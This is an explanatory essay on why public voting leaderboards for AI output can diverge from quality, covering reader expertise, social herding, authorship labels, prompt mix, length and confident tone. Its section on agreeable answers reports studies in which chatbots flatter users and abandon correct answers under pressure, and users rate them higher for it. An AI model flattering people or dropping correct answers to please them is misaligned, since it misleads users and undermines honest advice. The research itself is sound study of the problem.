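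The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On quality, the kappa values imply that two trained writers would choose the same prompted or human passage about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance. Two general readers would do so about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The general readers' preference for AI text is still statistically clear because it comes from 2,850 judgements. But the preference is slight and their tastes vary widely, so it poorly predicts which passage any one of them will like.

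After fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time on quality, and the general readers chose it 70% of the time. Fine-tuning reduced the difference between the groups from 229 points to 92, though it remained statistically significant.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) reports that the gap between trained writers and general readers nearly closed after fine-tuning. It appears to use the same writers and passages, with a smaller panel of 131 general readers, so it isn't an independent replication. The majority in each group decided each pair. Before fine-tuning, the human passage won on quality in 82.7% of pairs among trained writers and 44.0% among general readers, a difference of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the AI passage won in 62.2% of pairs among trained writers and 68.9% among general readers, a difference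 of 6.7 points. On style, the final difference was about one point.

With 90 pairs in the fine-tuned round, the 6.7-point difference has a standard error of around 7 points, so it is compatible with the 12-point difference the larger panel found. The larger panel gives the better estimate of the remaining difference.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also studied readers' reasons. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the sentence structure, and criticised repetition and overwriting. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of the novelist David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them.

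The trained writers weren't entirely neutral judges, because their own group wrote all the human passages, which probably reflected similar training. But they judged blind and preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages, so loyalty to human writing can't explain their choices.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before these experiments, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether AI could write as well as people. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that much of the conflict came from differences between readers. They reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Four of the datasets show how widely the results varied.

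| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader would rate higher. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions, without using information about the readers' backgrounds.

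This produced two groups. Most general readers fell into one, where sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most experts fell into the other, where the important features included the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in feeling. The literature students were split between the two.

The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from these data how much of the conflict it explains, because the groups read different texts. The business students compared a small AI model with average human writers, while the critics in the last row compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. If the two groups had swapped texts, the business students might have preferred the human stories too. The grouping of readers has the same problem, because a feature can help predict a person's choices only if the stories that person read differ in that feature. The experiment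 by Chakrabarty and colleagues is stronger evidence that readers matter, because both groups judged the same pairs.

Marco and colleagues also list a poetry study among the conflicting results, although their own analysis covers only stories. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five by famous poets and five by ChatGPT-3.5 in the style of other poets. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each one scored higher than every human poem.

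Probably few of the participants read poetry regularly. In a companion experiment with different people, 90% said they read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems partly because the poems were easier to understand. This fits with Marco and colleagues' results, in which readability was important to general readers.

The choice of poems also matters. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, points out that many of the human poems were difficult, and that poets such as Robert Frost or Tennyson might have done better with the same readers. Five poems are a small sample for drawing conclusions about human poetry in general.

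### Is expert taste only another taste?

A defender of public voting could reply that none of this shows the public is wrong. Experts and other readers like different kinds of writing, and most readers aren't experts. Marco and colleagues lean this way, suggesting that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers closer to the people who buy books, so a publisher who wants to know what will sell has good reason to ask such readers.

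The experts' higher agreement doesn't answer this. It shows that they apply similar standards, but people who attended similar programmes could have learned the same prejudices. Their standards also aren't completely fixed. One of the trained writers, after learning that they had chosen AI text, worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked the easier passage over the more distinctive one.

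Better evidence comes from what experts notice. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through an AI-detection program, which identified 97% of the prompted AI passages. Trained writers tended to reject the passages that the program rated most likely to be AI, while general readers did not. The writers were evidently responding to real patterns in the text, and clichés accounted for part of the effect. But readers can notice a cliché without minding it. The experiments didn't test whether general readers come to share the experts' taste after reading more, which would be needed to show that this taste is better by the public's own standards.

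Davis, a computer scientist, takes a stronger view. He compares a Walt Whitman poem with ChatGPT's imitation and calls it close to an objective truth that Whitman's is better, because researchers could measure how much richer and more sophisticated it is. He also accepts that a reader might reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. These positions are consistent because the richer poem may not be the one that someone with two minutes to spare enjoys more. Expertise helps people judge a poem's richness, but it gives them no authority over what others enjoy.

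### Error and honest disagreement

Voters can be wrong when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on taste. In Porter and Machery's companion experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by a human or an AI, and they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Davis found that a simple rule about rhyme and stanza form classifies about 88% of the same poems correctly. He chose the rule after seeing them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human poetry. The poems therefore contained useful clues, which most participants misread. The higher ratings that other participants gave the AI poems were not errors of this kind, because they were judgments of taste.

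The complaint about David Foster Wallace's long sentences is a preference when a voter uses it to judge which passage is better written, but a mistake when the voter uses it to conclude that the passage without them sounds more like Wallace.

A useful test is whether voters would change their minds if they knew more. Suppose one Arena voter prefers Llama 2's list for Lille because it includes a Michelin-starred restaurant, while a Lille resident votes against it because the restaurant has closed. The first voter would presumably switch on learning this, so a ranking by Lille residents would be more accurate for such requests. Now suppose the restaurant is open, and the resident votes for GPT-4's list because a boat tour sounds more fun. The two voters now disagree despite knowing the same facts, so a ranking by residents would differ without being more accurate.

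HUMAINE can't show why Magistral ranks lower among older people. They may like a different style of conversation, or they may have noticed mistakes that younger people missed. Checking the answers for accuracy, or showing the same conversations to both age groups, would help distinguish between these explanations.

If younger voters overlooked mistakes, their votes are a poor guide to accuracy for people of any age. But the age groups may simply have different tastes. In that case, Magistral's overall place, just behind the top two, is too low for the typical American under 35 and too high for the typical Briton over 55, and only separate rankings could suit both.

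## Can the way votes are collected decide the result?

Even with the same voters and works, a site can get a different ranking by collecting votes differently. It can show or hide earlier votes, name or omit the maker of each work, and ask which answer is better or which is easier to trust. These choices are part of the voting setup, which is everything about how a site gathers votes except who casts them. If the setup favours a particular work, that advantage is part of the systematic gap.

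### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

The clearest evidence on visible votes is older than generative AI. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment in which 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands on a website. About a fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started from zero, so if seeing them made no difference, all eight should have ended with similar rankings.

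The charts differed greatly between worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another, Salganik said in an interview carried by the radio station KWIT (2014). Luck alone would have caused some differences, because each song averaged only about 20 downloads per world. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the people who saw no download counts into random halves, each about as large as one world. The songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between these halves.

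Quality still mattered, if we take it to mean a song's popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The 14,341 people took part in two successive experiments with different layouts. The first showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, the eight worlds showed a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares the two. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them.

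| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Among people in the second experiment who saw no counts, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19. (The comparison between layouts isn't perfect, because 36% of the first experiment's visitors were women, compared with 74% of the second's.)

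The counts seem to have mainly affected which songs people played, and much less what they thought after listening. In the second experiment, 40.1% of plays led to a download in the worlds with visible counts, compared with 37.7% in the group without them. The median visitor played just one song, so a song that people overlooked early had little chance to recover. When Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with an older group, who played about twice as many songs each, success seemed more predictable.

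A song's average rank across the eight worlds was nearly the same under both layouts, with a correlation of 0.93. Averaging many histories would therefore measure the songs' appeal fairly well, but a real site has only one history.

A simple model shows why more votes don't cancel out the luck of the first few. Suppose two equally good pictures start with one like each, and each new visitor likes one of them, with a probability equal to its share of the likes so far. The first visitor gives one picture a 2–1 lead. The second likes the leader two times in three, so after two visitors the counts 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 are equally likely. After thousands of visitors, every possible split is still equally likely, so half the time one picture ends up with more than three quarters of the likes. If visitors ignored the counts and chose between the pictures at random, each picture would almost always have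 between 49% and 51% after 10,000 likes.

Real visitors don't follow the crowd this closely, but they can follow it even when the popularity counts they see are false. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 people in which the counts were reversed, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this didn't hold for the market as a whole.

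### One random upvote

When a highly rated item keeps getting high ratings, the early ratings may have influenced later voters, or the item may be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated these explanations with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no added vote.

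A random upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 50 viewers in 1,000 would normally have upvoted the comment, 66 would do so after the random upvote. It also raised final ratings by 25% on average. A random downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also prompted other people to correct it with upvotes, and the two effects eventually cancelled out.

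Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team also checked whether the random votes changed people's opinions or only changed who voted. They found little evidence that different kinds of people voted, but the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of the same users. So visible votes can affect opinion as well as attention, though attention seems to have mattered more for the songs.

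How much people herd depends on the subject. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, who worked on the song experiments, wondered whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to this site. The influence of a single vote, at least, is not limited to it. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that two computer scientists later added random votes to Reddit posts and found a large effect on scores after four days.

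Arena's blind voting avoids both kinds of influence. The two models write new answers for each visitor, so visitors can't see earlier votes on those answers. The answers appear together, so neither gets more attention because of past success. Arena shows some models more often than others, but that doesn't raise their expected scores. The public leaderboard could still influence a visitor, but only if the visitor guesses from an answer's style which model wrote it.

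A gallery sorted by likes has both problems. Suppose 1,000 visitors behave like those in the sorted song experiment, with half opening the top picture and 5% opening one in the middle. If 40% of the people who open each picture like it, the top one gains 200 likes and the middle one gains 20. The pictures are equally appealing, but one now appears ten times as popular, so the gallery will keep it at the top.

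### Who made it?

Organizers of contests that mix human and AI work have to decide whether to say which is which. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), Haverals and Martin tested how this decision affects pairwise votes. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They then asked 556 people which of the two passages, shown in random left-right order, better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, a second saw the correct ones, and a third saw them swapped. The last column converts the results to Arena's scale.

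| Labels | AI passage chosen | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 37 |
| Correct | 47.8% | −15 |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 81 |

Swapping the labels moved the result by almost 100 points, although the passages, the question and the pool of readers were the same. Correct labels alone turned a small AI lead into a rough tie.

One of these labels named Queneau, so part of the effect may come from the prestige of a published writer. Replacing people with AI judges wouldn't solve the problem. Swapping the labels changed the AI passage's share by 34.3 percentage points across 13 AI models, compared with 13.7 for people. The AI judges' preference for work labelled as human persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

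*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, 16 with a total of 27,491 people. The researchers kept the text the same and changed only what readers believed about its author. Here too, telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings, by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

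Not every study finds a penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 readers each rated one of two stories of about 200 words written by Claude. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 with no author line. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the results are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 0.2 points for the AI label to a penalty of about 0.6. A 6.2% drop from 4.72 would be 0.29 points, which is within that range, so this study doesn't contradict the larger one.

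There may also be real exceptions. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Singapore study in which AI-made pop songs drew stronger positive emotions when listeners believed AI had made them. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers with a positive view of AI were much more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI work than readers with a negative view were. The size of a label's effect therefore depends partly on who is voting.

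A label saying who made a work can affect its rating nearly as much as the work itself. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. Participants who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems 1.12 points higher than the human ones. Other participants rated the same ten poems 0.81 points higher if they believed named poets had written all of them than if they believed an AI program had. If the two effects add up, correct labels would cut the AI poems' lead to about 0.3 points.

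People can still guess whether a picture is human or AI work when the labels are hidden. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human or AI work and then named a favourite. The 9,152 people who did both were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. This held for both AI-made and human-made favourites.

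The data can't show whether people liked a picture more because they thought a person had made it, or thought a person had made it because they liked it. If the first explanation is even partly right, a blind contest still penalises pictures that look AI-made.

Whether a site should hide the labels depends on what it wants to measure. If quality means how well a text reads on its own, any effect of the author's name is part of the systematic gap. Someone who values a poem as the expression of another person's experience would reasonably disagree, because the blind score leaves out something important to them.

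### The prompts voters choose

Visitors to Arena and to compar:IA, the French government's site, write their own prompts. The French site suggests some prompts, but visitors use the suggestions for less than 6% of their queries. Visitors therefore choose the tasks as well as judging which model did them better.

On compar:IA, 14.3% of prompts are about education and 3.2% are about health. If a model improved its win rate by 10 percentage points on education prompts alone, its overall win rate would rise by about 1.4 points. The same improvement on health prompts would add about 0.3 points. Nobody chose to weight the topics this way. Termignon and colleagues suggest that education's share is so large because schools and universities use the site.

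A change in the mix can reverse a result. Suppose model A beats model B in 65% of votes on coding prompts but only 43% on everything else. If coding makes up a share $w$ of the prompts, A's overall share of the votes is

$$0.65w + 0.43(1-w)$$

| Coding share | A's share of votes | A's lead (Arena points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.130 + 0.344 = 47.4% | −18 |
| 32% | 0.208 + 0.292 = 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.390 + 0.172 = 56.2% | 43 |

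Model B leads by 18 points when coding makes up 20% of prompts, and model A leads by 43 points when it makes up 60%. The models and the voters' preferences on each kind of prompt are the same in both cases. A software company whose staff use a model almost entirely for coding should choose A, even if B ranks first on a leaderboard with 20% coding prompts.

Easy prompts make models look alike. When an Arena user asked which of two films came out first, both models answered correctly, so the user had little reason to prefer either. Suppose model A would win 64% of votes against model B on hard prompts, a lead of 100 rating points, but half of all prompts are so easy that the answers are equally good. If voters declare ties on the easy prompts or pick a side at random, A's overall share falls to 57% and its lead to about 50 points.

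The site also needs more votes to detect this smaller lead. If voters call ties on the easy prompts, it needs about twice as many, because half the votes provide no information. If they choose at random instead, it needs about four times as many, because those votes also add noise.

A low share of hard prompts doesn't change which model is ahead in this example. It could if A were better only on hard prompts and B were slightly better on easy ones. B could then lead a ranking based mostly on easy prompts, even though A was much better at the tasks where the choice of model matters most.

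### Order, wording and follow-up questions

Some voters may prefer whichever answer they see first. Suppose 10% of voters always choose the left-hand answer, and the others prefer model A 64% of the time. If A is always on the left, it gets 67.6% of the votes and appears to lead by 128 points. If it is always on the right, it gets 57.6% and appears to lead by 53. Assigning sides at random prevents the bias from favouring either model, though the votes that always go to the left then narrow the gap slightly, as careless votes do. Arena had to correct for an advantage to the left-hand model in votes it added in May 2026.

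The order of questions may matter less. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 65 people rated 60 images for attractiveness and judged whether a computer had made each one. They gave lower ratings to the images they thought a computer had made, whichever task came first.

The wording of the question can matter a great deal. Todasco and Cesare asked every reader how much they enjoyed the story and how likely they were to recommend it. Across all readers, enjoyment averaged 4.9 out of 7 and recommendation 4.0. An equal drop for every story wouldn't change the ranking, but these two stories swapped places. *Firefly Summer* led on enjoyment, 5.08 to 4.76, and *The Endless Summer* led on recommendation, 4.06 to 3.99. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, so the swap is only an example of how easily the choice of question could decide a close contest.

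People in the HUMAINE study called ties far more often when judging trust, ethics and safety than when choosing an overall winner. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* describes a pooled analysis in which an AI label moderately lowered people's judgements of an artwork's meaning and the skill behind it, but had only a small effect on how much they liked it. AI entries in a contest with visible labels would therefore probably do worse if voters were asked to reward skill than if they were asked to pick their favourite.

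Different measures can also agree. In the song experiments, listeners gave star ratings and chose which songs to download, and songs with higher average ratings tended to be downloaded more often, with a correlation of 0.87.

There is much less evidence on conversation length. Early Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and each had at least one, so at least 70% ended after a single reply. Visitors to compar:IA can react to individual messages or vote on the whole conversation. Its leaderboard combines the two, so it mixes first impressions with more considered judgments.

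The same arithmetic applies to conversation length as to prompts. If A wins 56% of votes after one reply but only 42% after a longer conversation, and 30% of conversations are longer, A gets 51.8% of the votes and ranks above B. Someone who usually works through a problem over many messages would still be better off with B.

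## Do voters reward quality or the appearance of quality?

An Arena visitor can see at a glance how long an answer is, whether it has headings and how sure it sounds. Checking whether it is correct takes much longer, and many visitors ask because they don't know the answer. So voters rely partly on cues, visible features that usually go with quality. This works as long as the cue is hard to produce without the quality. A person who writes a detailed, well-organised guide to Lille has probably been there, but a language model can write an equally detailed guide that recommends a restaurant that has closed.

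Suppose the longer of two answers is also the better one in 70% of ordinary pairs. A voter who always picks the longer answer is then right 70% of the time. If padding unrelated to quality decides which answer is longer in half of all pairs, the voter is right in only 50% of those pairs and still 70% of the rest, or 60% overall. If padding always makes the worse answer longer in those pairs, the voter is right only 35% of the time overall and would do better by picking the shorter answer.

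When voters reward a cue that isn't part of how quality is defined, their votes add to the systematic gap between ratings and quality. These votes affect the ranking only if some models show more of the cue than others. If every model wrote in bullet points, for example, bullet points wouldn't help any of them.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news, describe products and write how-to guides, sometimes telling them to sound cautious and uncertain and sometimes authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who hadn't seen these instructions marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully marked a sample themselves.

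The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall grew with the confidence of the answer. It was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers with no instruction about tone, and 22 for assertive ones. (These figures treat the researchers' own marking as the truth and leave out answers in which the model refused the request.)

Assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the marks, since better answers may naturally sound more confident. Instructing models to sound uncertain also changed more than their tone. They refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and their answers tended to be shorter.

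The effort of checking seems to explain part of the result. Crowdworkers agreed closely about whether a model had refused a request, which is easy to see, but less about whether it had made a factual error. Refusals also lowered the overall marks far more than factual errors did. Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers some answers written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged the facts.

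In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found something similar with answers that contained deliberate flaws. Raters were more lenient towards answers with factual errors than towards answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so the size of these effects may differ today.

### Length and formatting

In *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's own researchers at LMSYS tried to measure how much style affects its ranking. They considered the length of an answer and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it contained.

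For each battle, the method first calculates how much the two answers differ on each feature. For length, this is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The method then rescales the four differences so that their effects are comparable, and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

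$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The terms $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the rescaled differences in style, and the weights $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$ measure how strongly each difference is associated with winning. The calculation estimates the weights and the models' strengths together, and can separate them because each model's answers vary in style. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the calculation attributes the difference to length. Each strength $\xi$ then estimates how well a model would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

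Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Arena points, which would raise its share of the votes from 50% to 56% in an otherwise even contest. The same difference in lists adds about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, or about 19 points. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the higher weight included some of the effect of length.

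The table shows how the adjustments changed the overall rank of some of the models.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
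| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but the larger Grok-2 fell from a three-way tie for second to fifth. The changes in score were probably less dramatic than the changes in rank, because five models had originally tied for sixth and a few points could separate them. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

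Adjusting for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length did, even though length has the larger weight. A model's adjustment depends on the weight multiplied by how much its style differs from its rivals', so Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than they did.

The adjusted ranking may still differ from the true order of quality. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. If a model gains 43 points from its longer answers, and 20 of those points come from steps that readers needed, an adjustment that removes all 43 underrates the model by 20.

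*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena gives the same warning about that version, since cheerful answers may also be better.

A large part of voters' preference for longer answers depends on what they asked for. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to a section of Arena for models that search the web. Length had a weight of 0.334 across all requests but only 0.156 when the voter wanted to look up a fact. We would expect such a difference if longer answers are sometimes more useful.

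### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation suggests that a reader could check the claim, but checking means opening the page and finding the right passage. Few people are likely to do that for every citation before voting on an answer that has six.

Search Arena collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025, and answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims. The model then compared each claim with the web page cited for it and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

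Supporting citations were associated with winning (weight 0.29), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no clear effect. Some irrelevant citations linked to pages on a loosely related subject. Others accompanied claims that went slightly beyond the page's content, which a voter would easily miss even after opening the page.

These weights are correlations too. A detailed answer makes more claims and so has more citations of every kind, which means that some voters who seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations may have been rewarding detail. Still, if voters had checked the sources, supporting citations should have had much higher weights than irrelevant ones.

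Voters seemed to react to where citations came from. After allowing for the number of citations, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and those that cited technology sites, blogs or social media did slightly better. In the losing answers that Miroyan and colleagues inspected, the Wikipedia article was often too general or too old for the question. For a question about recent sports news, for example, the winning answer cited a news outlet's sports pages. These voters may have been rewarding more suitable sources.

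### Agreeable answers

People often ask chatbots for feedback on their opinions, writing or behaviour, and a model can please them by agreeing. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". Unlike padding and irrelevant citations, it can affect what people do next.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour.

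Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the supportive AI more and were more willing to use it again. But those who got support were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who got criticism. A friendlier, more human tone made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so participants seem to have been rewarding the verdict.

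The experiments had no neutral reply, so the higher marks may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots (one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging) and choose which to continue with. The agreeable one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected if all three were equally popular.

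Most of these people probably weren't mistaking agreement for good advice. Those who picked the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, so their choices measured quality well if quality means feeling understood. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated an agreeable chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

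The drawbacks of an agreeable chatbot may appear only later. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the agreeable version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). A vote cast right after a conversation can't reflect an effect that takes weeks to develop.

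More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default version of one OpenAI model with versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They also had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version and rate it out of 5.

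| Version | Right answers after pressure | Result with users |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction (3.76 for satisfaction) |
| Default | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction (4.41) |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | No significant difference from default |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from default |

The users never saw the accuracy test, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less reliable model. They may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to improve their emails. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly, so the version that users in the first experiment liked least was just as helpful, at least on this fairly easy task.

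Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that extra flattery can lower ratings. They had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing or sharing money, some with a chatbot's help. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial inclination. A more flattering version was 59 points more likely to do so, and people rated it less useful and less enjoyable.

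The advice did less harm than in the experiments on personal conflicts. People who started with opposite inclinations made more similar decisions after talking to the default chatbot, and they did better on questions with a right answer. The chatbot favoured each person's initial view but still gave them useful information.

These results are compatible if ratings rise with agreeableness up to roughly the level of current models, then flatten or fall. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest existing models may already be close to the level users like best. A developer would then gain little by making a typical model more flattering (OpenAI withdrew one such version of GPT-4o in 2025) but could lose votes by making it more willing to disagree.

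None of these experiments used Arena votes. How much flattery affects Arena's ranking depends on how often visitors ask for feedback on themselves or their ideas, because a request for a computer program leaves much less room for it.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people ranking images mistake an attractive face for a better picture. They showed 47 people 20 sets of four faces each and said all the pictures were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked each set by fidelity and quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

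The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, which should have been about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were asked about fidelity, though the tendency was stronger among those who ranked by aesthetic preference.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and AI images. From each set of four, they took the less attractive real face and the more attractive AI face, and used the participants' rankings to decide which won. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the comparisons in random order. They also ran it with the more attractive real faces against the less attractive AI ones. The table gives the leads in Elo points.

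| Pairing | Average attractiveness | Ranked by fidelity | Ranked by aesthetic preference | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive AI | Real 34.1, AI 67.9 | AI by 117 | AI by 131 | AI by 124 |
| More attractive real, less attractive AI | Real 63.5, AI 53.7 | AI by 3 | Real by 24 | Real by 12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about two thirds of the votes. Real photographs would have ranked second, clearly behind AI images, on a leaderboard meant to measure realism.

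The reversed pairing gave real photographs only a small lead, but it was a much weaker test because the difference in attractiveness was 9.8 points, compared with 33.8 in the original pairing. A straight line through the two combined results implies that each point of attractiveness adds about 3 Elo points, and that AI images would lead by about 19 Elo points if the faces were equally attractive. The AI images may have had some other appeal, or the effect may not be linear, but two results aren't enough to tell which.

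The 124-point lead may also be too high. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face first could have led them to rate it as more attractive. The simulation then used those ratings to choose the faces. Mannering and colleagues give a standard error of only 0.6 points for each competitor's score, but this reflects the number of simulations and leaves out the uncertainty from having just 47 participants. They describe the result as a possible weakness of image leaderboards and did not measure how far any existing one is distorted.

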